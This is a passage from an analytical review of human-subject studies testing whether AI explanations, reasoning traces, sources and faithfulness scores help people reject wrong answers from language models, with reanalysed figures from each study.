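Neither Danry and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues varied faithfulness. Both gave a language model a verdict or answer and had the model justify it, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations for right answers were therefore no more faithful than the others, and the only difference was that the conclusion they supported was true.

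## Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Danry and colleagues found that wrong verdicts mislead people more when they come with deceptive explanations. Faithful explanations might have the opposite effect, because users who see that the true reason for an answer is bad, as with "referee" in the cake post, can reject the answer.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations seldom help people reject wrong answers. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the answer is right. They call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for that purpose.

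### Verifying the answer or understanding the model

Their main example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it answers "yes" without an explanation, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works however the AI found the path, even if it guessed. But a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, because another path may exist, so the user still has to search.

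Highlighting part of a text can let readers verify an answer in one task but not in another. Suppose a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose a classifier labels a film review "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may well have caused the label, but the rest of the review is damning, and the reader can learn this only by reading it.

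Fok and Weld accept that a faithful explanation can expose a serious flaw, for instance if a model bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung. But they argue that this rarely improves decisions, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, as in the film review, and can also give right answers for bad reasons. For example, the sports club's classifier correctly flags "The referee is a thieving rat", but does so because of the word "referee". A moderator who rejects the flag for that reason lets an insult through. To avoid this mistake, the moderator has to judge the post without relying on the explanation, which therefore doesn't save any work.

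As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the same result. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The tasks also differ, since people can look up the answer to a trivia question but can't yet verify whether a defendant will reoffend.

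Having a person and an AI together outperform either one alone is also a different goal from having the person reject wrong answers. In another of their examples, Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake 50%, and the AI 10%. If explanations let both people recognise every right answer from the AI, and they solve the remaining problems themselves, Avery will be right 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of the time, and Blake 55%. Both reject all of the AI's wrong answers, but how much they gain depends on how accurate they are without it.

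Fok and Weld's argument is about single decisions. They concede that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI can do, and may help developers find faults. For example, a moderator who has seen an explanation mark the word "referee" can check every later flag on a post about referees more carefully.

If faithfulness matters for single decisions, people should reject more wrong answers when they see faithful explanations than when they see equally plausible unfaithful ones. If what matters is whether readers can verify the answer, even an unfaithful explanation should help them reject wrong answers when it contains something they can check.

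### Exam questions that participants could not solve

The engineering exam questions that Palod and colleagues used made verification difficult on purpose. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and the researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- One group saw only the answer.
- Another also saw R1's raw reasoning trace.
- A third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.
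- A fourth saw a one-sided explanation by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which received the question and R1's answer with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.
- The last group saw V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
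| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't tell right answers from wrong ones without more information, which would mean that the explanations helped.

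The percentages imply that the answer-only group and the for-and-against group had 24 members each, not 25. The 24 people who saw only answers accepted 58 of 96 right answers and 52 of 96 wrong ones, so their false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 52 / 110, or 47.3%. The 25 people who saw traces accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, so theirs was 54 / 129, or 41.9%. The paper's claim that traces raise acceptance regardless of correctness doesn't fit its data, because traces raised acceptance of right answers but left acceptance of wrong ones at about 54%. The claim fits one-sided explanations better, where acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points.

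Most of these differences could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. If every judgement counts as independent, which is a generous assumption, the rise in accepted right answers has a p-value of about 0.03 for traces and 0.04 for one-sided explanations. None of the differences in accepted wrong answers is close to significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of traces on the acceptance of wrong answers runs from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise, so the data are compatible with either serious harm or a real benefit. Half of the judgements of wrong answers also concern the same two questions, which every participant saw.

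Most participants could not solve the problems, so it is unclear how traces helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, if they did. Even when participants said they could not solve a question at all, their judgements were right more often with a trace (58.9%) than with the answer only (46.7%). When they said they already knew the answer, they did best with no explanation (80.0%).

One clue comes from a question that participants answered after each judgement, about whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply these counts for the trace group:

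| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

Participants accepted nearly every answer when the trace made sense to them, and rejected most wrong answers only when it did not. R1 may write more confusing traces when a problem is too hard for it. If so, confusion would be a rough warning sign even for people who cannot check the mathematics. However, participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they had just judged its answer wrong.

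### Explanations that people find helpful

In 83.0% of cases, participants rated the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was 72.4% for arguments on both sides, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for traces. The explanations that people most often credited with revealing R1's reasoning therefore came from V3, which never saw R1's trace. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the clearest result Palod and colleagues obtained.

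The length of the traces is probably part of the reason for the lower ratings. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people described traces as too long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model corrected itself, and some turned to a web search instead. But people also rated the summaries lower than the one-sided explanations, even though both had a 250-word limit. A direct argument from the problem to the answer is probably easier to follow than even a short account of a model's attempts. Some participants may also have thought the question was about understanding the solution rather than the model.

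People's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same problems with GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Every reasoning trace originally reached the right answer, but the researchers planted one error in some of them. Participants most liked the format that stated a plan and then carried it out, but with it they located only 57.1% of the errors and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct traces. With plain step-by-step traces, they located 95.5% of the errors and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct traces.

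Each person saw only one trace per format in this task, so the false-alarm rates are probably 5 in 26 and 2 in 26. The difference in locating errors is more substantial. The task was easier than ordinary use, though, because participants could compare six versions of the same solution, some with an error and some without. Lim and colleagues chose problems that GPT-5 had solved in every format, so the results don't measure how often people would accept a wrong answer.

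### Arguments for and against an answer

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 110 of 192 answers, as many as those who saw only answers, but their 110 included seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones. On a question about the value of an integral, R1 correctly chose option A. V3's argument against this answer listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign that would lead to option B, but no actual mistake in the solution. A reader who can't do the calculation may still notice that such objections are hypothetical.

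Seven answers are not much evidence, but an earlier experiment found a larger effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as deceptive as possible, and half were true. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations, which included a verdict, were right for 78% of the claims.

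| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

One-sided explanations raised accuracy by 26 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by 14 points when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides removed the harm but also about half of the benefit, and both changes are significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.008). Some of the improvement on wrong verdicts may have occurred because the group that saw both sides received no verdict to copy. That does not apply to the study by Palod and colleagues, where participants saw R1's answer in every group.

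Which format produces more right judgements depends on how often the model is right. Call that share r. With the rates that Si and colleagues found, the expected accuracy is:

- one-sided explanation = 0.87r + 0.35(1 − r)
- arguments for and against = 0.73r + 0.56(1 − r)

The two are equal when r is 0.60. The same calculation with the acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues gives 0.64. When the model is right more often than these break-even points, one-sided explanations lead to more right judgements overall. The case for showing both sides therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even points rise to 0.82 and 0.84. These figures assume people would behave the same way with a more accurate model, but they would probably trust it more.

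The two-sided arguments also support Fok and Weld's position. ChatGPT wrote a case for each side on request, so at least one of the two cannot be its reason for believing or doubting the claim, yet people used them to reject falsehoods. In 27% of their comments about their decisions, participants noted that both sides had reached the same conclusion. For example, even the argument supporting a claim about "the only" original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* mentioned more than one sled.

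The method fails when the text contains nothing to check. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers, with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third, and its argument against gave the the true rank, fifth. Neither argument gave readers a way to tell which rank was right, and some participants chose the wrong one.

### Contradictions and sources

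An explanation can also contain evidence against the answer it is meant to support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it explained the answer and whether it linked to sources. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to justify.

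| What the chatbot gave besides its answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the questions led them toward the wrong answer. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that decrease, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

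An explanation without sources lowered false trust from about 54% to 51%, even though people gave more wrong answers when the chatbot was wrong. As in the earlier example with 100 answers, false trust does not reflect this harm.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). They agreed about 73% of the time when there was no explanation, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in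 other ways.

The Brazil explanation is unfaithful because ChatGPT wrote it to justify an answer that someone else had chosen. It still gave readers the numbers they needed to refute that answer, as Fok and Weld would predict. Participants in the study by Si and colleagues also found evidence against ChatGPT's answers in its explanations. One claim stated where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried. ChatGPT called it false, but its explanation confirmed both places. One participant commented that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Of the comments from people who had rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, 41% mentioned such contradictions.

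But people often do not check an answer even when they can. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Even those who clicked gave the wrong final answer almost two-thirds of the time in these cases.

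### True statements in support of wrong advice

People with relevant training can check more of an explanation, but this does not always stop them from accepting wrong answers. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant saw a quarter of the images with no explanation, a quarter with a written one, a quarter with a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI's suggestion, and a quarter with both. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct.

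Across all images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points lower than with both. The most harmful combination was a wrong suggestion with a mostly correct written explanation. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.

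The last result shows the same problem as the film review, this time in medicine. An explanation may correctly describe a shadow in the lung but give the wrong diagnosis for it. A clinician can check the description against the X-ray and find it accurate without learning whether the diagnosis is right. Explanations therefore help people reject wrong answers only if they let readers check enough facts to determine the right answer.

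When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice (mostly correct explanations for right advice, mostly incorrect ones for wrong advice), participants were 7.1 points more accurate with text and a heat map than with text alone. A heat map shows where to look, which may make it easier to compare the sentence with the image. Participants' ratings of the formats did not match these results. They liked heat maps alone least, and thought the AI that used them was 17% less accurate than the one that wrote explanations, although both were equally accurate.

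Ordinary readers also respond to whether reasoning is correct, but they are influenced by how confident it sounds too. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the reasoning*, asked 68 people to check facts with a language model's answers and reasoning. The researchers varied whether the reasoning was correct, whether its wording was confident or uncertain, and whether it appeared at once, after a delay or on request. People were more likely to follow the advice when the reasoning was correct, so they presumably noticed some of the errors. Confident wording also made them more likely to follow it, and uncertain wording made them less likely to, even though the researchers had chosen the wording. The timing made no significant difference.

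### Which studies varied faithfulness

None of these studies gave people explanations that the researchers had tested and found to be faithful or unfaithful. They varied other things:

| Study | Readers | What the researchers varied | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | About 125 high-school graduates | Origin and form of the explanation, correctness of the answer | May have varied, but not measured |
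| Si and colleagues | 80 online participants | Presence of an explanation, passages or arguments on both sides | Not varied |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults | Presence of an explanation or sources, correctness of the answer | Not varied |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students | Text, heat map, both or neither, and factual correctness | Not measured |
| Sun, Wei and colleagues | 68 online participants | Correctness, wording and timing of the reasoning | Not varied |
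| Lim and colleagues | 50 people recruited in university classes | Format of the reasoning, planted errors | Not varied |

Palod and colleagues provide the nearest comparison with human readers. R1's trace may have influenced its answer, while V3's one-sided explanation came after the answer and could not have influenced it. If people could benefit from this difference, they should have rejected more wrong answers with traces than with one-sided explanations. They accepted 54% of wrong answers with traces and 58% with one-sided explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted 75% and 74% of right answers, respectively. But the comparison could have hidden an effect of faithfulness, because traces can also be unfaithful and the two kinds of text differed in length and style.

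Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, came closer to varying faithfulness itself, but their readers were language models, not people. Their forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use. For this type of model, SHAP scores can divide each forecast exactly among the inputs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into written explanations and then acted as the readers. In five experiments with 2,730 judgements in total, explanations never significantly improved the readers' accuracy.

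In one experiment, readers estimated how large a forecast's error was, and some were given a swapped explanation, which described a different week's forecast. Readers were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the swapped one, and none of these differences is significant. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the swapped one. All the readers also saw the SHAP scores, so they could have noticed that the swapped text didn't match.

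Another experiment tested whether faithful explanations help readers reject bad forecasts. The researchers corrupted records of past electricity use, making them too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The forecasting model processed the false records as usual, and the explanations accurately described which inputs produced each forecast. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one (p = 0.0003).

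A faithful account of the calculation did not help because the fault was in the records, not in how the model used them. To detect it, a reader had to compare the records with a household's normal usage for that season. The explanations presented the inputs as ordinary reasons for the forecast, which may have made that comparison seem unnecessary. People might do better than the language models did. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models matched human judgements of explanations on broad qualities but were less reliable at verifying numbers, and this task depended on numbers.

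## Helping readers check an explanation

When the sports club's moderator sees "referee" marked in the cake post, they need to find out whether the word caused the flag and whether the post is offensive. A faithfulness score, or an explanation written from words shown to have affected the classifier's decision, helps with the first question. Source documents and error detectors help with the second. Researchers have tried all of these, and often call the aim "trust calibration" in both cases.

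### Showing a faithfulness score

The most direct remedy is to print a number next to the explanation. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tried this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Their number, the F-score, suits explanations that imitate the model with a simpler one around a particular input, as LIME does. The tester makes many altered copies of the input and runs both models on them:

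F-score = copies on which both models give the same or a similar output / all copies

The participants judged images, not text. They had to tell male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from similar-looking viceroys, and pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The researchers taught only the students how to sex butterflies, which made them the experts on that task. The doctors were the experts on the X-rays, and both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys.

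Each task had four images, supposedly from four different models that were all 97% accurate. Each image's explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image and came with a very high or very low F-score, such as 0.95 or 0.05. Participants then rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers drew the highlights in a graphics program and chose the scores themselves, so the study tests how people respond to a stated score, not whether they can perceive faithfulness.

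The table shows how many points each change added to the average recommendation.

| Group and task | Relevant highlight instead of irrelevant, high F-score | Relevant highlight instead of irrelevant, low F-score | High F-score instead of low, relevant highlight | High F-score instead of low, irrelevant highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, butterfly sex (untaught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
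| Students, butterfly sex (taught) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on an explanation's faithfulness, while experts base theirs on whether it agrees with what they know. The result for experts is solid. A relevant highlight significantly raised their recommendations in every comparison, including those from the species task, by about 1 to 1.8 points. One doctor wrote that a heat map in the right place was "more important than any F value stats".

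The result for laypeople comes almost entirely from doctors looking at butterflies. Students who judged X-rays hardly responded to the F-score, and when the highlight was relevant, the doctors responded to it more than the students did. Of the four lay comparisons, only the 0.80 in the first row is significant, with a p-value of about 0.0008. The correct significance threshold is 0.05 divided by 36 tests, or 0.0014, and the asterisks in the paper's tables follow it. The paper misstates the threshold as 0.0001, which this result would miss.

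A low F-score also may not be a reason to trust a model less, because the score describes the explanation. A reader who sees 0.05 should ignore the highlight and fall back on the model's 97% accuracy. An irrelevant highlight should lower trust most when its score is high, because then the model really does rely on the wrong part of the input. Yet when the highlight was irrelevant, the F-score changed the experts' average recommendation by at most 0.11 points. The experts did discount unfaithful explanations a little, since a relevant highlight always raised their recommendations less when the score was low. For doctors viewing X-rays, the effect of a relevant highlight fell from 1.81 to 1.11 points, when ideally it would have fallen to zero.

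Real scores would also be harder to use than 0.05 and 0.95, and they can mislead. Suppose the club's classifier accepts a harmless post and 95 of 100 altered copies of it. A simple model that accepts everything gets an F-score of 0.95 without identifying any reason for the decision. Other faithfulness tests often disagree with one another, and some produce only an average for a whole dataset, which would be little help to the moderator in judging one flag. Current metrics are not reliable enough to justify showing the moderator a single score. A designer could instead report the result of one test, such as "Without the word 'referee', the classifier accepts this post." This doesn't show that the explanation is complete, but the moderator can understand exactly what was tested.

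### Writing explanations from important words

A system can also look for the words that mattered first and then write its explanation around them. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, do this with T5 and BART, two older language models with fewer than a billion parameters each. Their method, G-Tex, has four steps:

1. Train the model to predict labels only.
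2. Use its attention weights to find the most important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases.
3. Link these words in a graph, a network that determines which words exchange information.
4. Add a layer that processes the graph, and train the model to produce a label and a written explanation together.

The highlights describe the model from step 1. Further training changes the model, so the final version may reach the same label in another way.

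Yuan and colleagues used the word-insertion test, which adds an adjective to the input. An explanation fails if the adjective changes the label but the explanation doesn't mention it. The largest improvement in their main results was with BART on ComVE, a dataset in which the model must pick which of two statements contradicts common sense. The share of all inputs with a failed explanation fell from 70.5% to 58.3%.

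Most of that gain came from labels changing less often, which has little to do with the explanations. An input can fail only if an adjective changes its label, and judging by the published rates, the share of inputs with a changed label fell from about 77% to 66%. Among those inputs, the failure rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%. If labels had changed as often as before, the improvement would have been about 2.5 percentage points instead of 12.2. More stable labels may make a model better, but they don't necessarily make its explanations more faithful.

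The gain is more convincing on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Among inputs with a changed label, T5's failure rate fell from 47.7% to between 33% and 34%. Elsewhere the method had no effect or made results worse. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, every BART explanation failed with or without the graph. On ComVE, using pairs of words or phrases with T5 raised the share of failed inputs from 69% to between 76% and 77%, yet an appendix lists both increases as significant improvements.

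Three doctoral students rated the explanations for coverage, repetition, contradictions and overall quality. On e-SNLI, explanations based on pairs of words got the highest rating for overall quality, 6.37 out of 7. This rating measures plausibility, and the study did not measure trust.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, use a similar idea to explain why a model is unsure. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, then assigns a probability p to each of three labels: "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

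uncertainty = −Σ p × ln(p)

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.39, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.94. Three equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10.

The method, called CLUE, uses attention weights to find pairs of phrases that connect the claim with the evidence, or one piece of evidence with the other. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model then writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention towards those phrases as it writes.

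Sun and colleagues tested the explanations with similar insertions. They calculated the correlation between how much each word changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it. Across three models and two datasets, explanations from an ordinary prompt scored between −0.13 and −0.03, so they tended to mention the words that changed the uncertainty less. CLUE's explanations scored between 0.005 and 0.089 without steering and between 0.020 and 0.102 with it.

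The correlations are in the right direction but tiny. A correlation of 0.102 means that whether the explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in the word's effect. Four of the six scores with steering are significant at p < 0.01, but the test treats 7,200 insertions as independent when they come from only 600 inputs. CLUE with steering had a much smaller advantage in a further experiment with three pieces of evidence, where it scored 0.13 and the ordinary prompt scored 0.08.

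Errors in the early steps can also reach the reader. Of 150 pairs the researchers checked by hand, 35 contained an incomplete or vague phrase, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those mistakes appeared in the explanations.

Twelve people then ranked three explanations, two of them from CLUE, for each of 40 claims. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, about the same as the 67% expected from a random order. CLUE did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness (73%) and avoiding repetition (76%). People slightly preferred the CLUE version without steering, although it was less faithful. Sun and colleagues suspect that steering makes the model repeat fragments of phrases, which sound unnatural.

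### Putting evidence beside the explanation

Warren and colleagues tested CLUE on users in a fact-checking experiment. One group read CLUE explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another read ordinary explanations of its verdict, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. All three groups could also open the evidence.

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. The ordinary explanation quoted evidence that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. According to the CLUE explanation, the AI was less certain because the words "never generate" in the evidence matched the claim. But those words came from a headline denying that a professor had made the claim. If the CLUE explanation is faithful, the AI responded to the matching words even though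 they were part of a denial. The explanation looks odd, like "referee" in the cake post, but it might teach a user something about the system.

Participants could either use the AI's verdict or do more research, so if few of them used a wrong verdict, they were cautious but did not necessarily recognise the error.

| What participants saw with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
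|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty (CLUE) | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect these rates or stated trust. People in the CLUE group used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones.

Both kinds of explanation opened with a statement that they listed the parts of the evidence with "the most impact" on the AI. The researchers produced the ordinary explanations by asking the model to justify its verdict, without measuring any impact. CLUE starts from a measurement, but it scored only about 0.1 for this model on the same collection of claims, and the researchers edited some of the explanations afterwards. The two kinds may therefore have differed too little in faithfulness for participants to benefit, even if a larger difference would have helped them.

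Participants said they based 67.8% of their decisions on the evidence and 51.8% on the explanation (they could name more than one). Warren and colleagues plausibly credit the evidence with helping people judge the AI, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The study by Kim and colleagues is better support because it compared answers with and without sources.

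Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its format, language and use of statistics. One trusted documents with "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified the sources.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gives readers a more detailed comparison. The tool splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims from a set of scientific papers. Readers can see which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims it leaves out. In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited two language-model drafts about Mars missions. They could question a chatbot about four papers, using PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other.

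| Measure | Source citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

The reliance score is 1 minus the share of the text that a participant changed, ignoring minor words. If a draft has 200 words, not counting minor ones, and a participant replaces 50 of them, the score is 0.75. PaperTrail lowered trust without leading people to edit more.

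Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. They had about 20 minutes per task, answers took around 90 seconds to arrive, and the interface was crowded. One participant said they relied on the AI more because time was short. Another spent the session asking questions to verify the answers but was scored as completely reliant because they edited nothing.

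The tool also checked the chatbot's answers, but the reliance score measured changes to the draft. A participant could discover that the answers omitted a lot and still see no reason to change a particular sentence in the draft. This alone could cause trust to change without a change in reliance.

It is also unclear whether the drop in trust was an improvement. The researchers did not vary the quality of the answers, so they could not test whether trust fell more for bad answers than for good ones. Even a good short answer will omit something from four long papers, and PaperTrail shows each omission on a red card. Poor usability may also have lowered trust. People who found PaperTrail harder to use trusted the language model less, with a correlation of 0.73.

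PaperTrail and the evidence documents help readers check whether an answer agrees with its sources. Some researchers also call this agreement faithfulness, but it is different from faithfulness to the model. A chatbot can generate an answer from its training alone that matches the paper, and neither interface would show that it hadn't used the paper.

### Inspecting a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces are often too long for people to check line by line. *ReasonDiag*, the tool presented in *When the Chain Breaks*, splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual statements with a web search and translates reasoning steps into formal logic so that a program can test whether they follow. The reader sees suspected errors in red, with lines leading to the later steps that depend on them.

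Annotators labeled 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were actually wrong. GPT-5, when simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. ReasonDiag's designers accepted more false alarms because a reader can dismiss a false alarm, whereas finding a missed error means searching the whole trace. That is reasonable if readers check the flags and don't assume that unflagged sentences are correct.

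Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. In a subtraction problem, one participant followed the red lines back from the final answer to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. They were less satisfied with how clearly it showed errors spreading (5.44), and some could not follow the lines when there were too many.

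The paper concludes that the tool works better than reading plain text, but its procedure includes no group that read plain text. It also reports what participants thought of their performance, not how many errors they found or wrong answers they rejected. The earlier study by Lim and colleagues is a reason for caution, because the format people liked most was poor for finding errors.

ReasonDiag checks whether a trace is correct, not whether it is faithful, so it does not flag a valid argument for omitting the hint that led to the answer.

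The lines between steps could make this problem worse. They show which sentences appear to depend on which, according to a language model that reads the text. Levy and colleagues found that these apparent dependencies poorly predicted what happened when they deleted a sentence, and ReasonDiag's designers did not run that test. One participant concluded from the diagram that a model had gathered facts about a baseball player and then "abandoned" that line of reasoning. The text does read that way, but those facts may still have influenced the model's answer.
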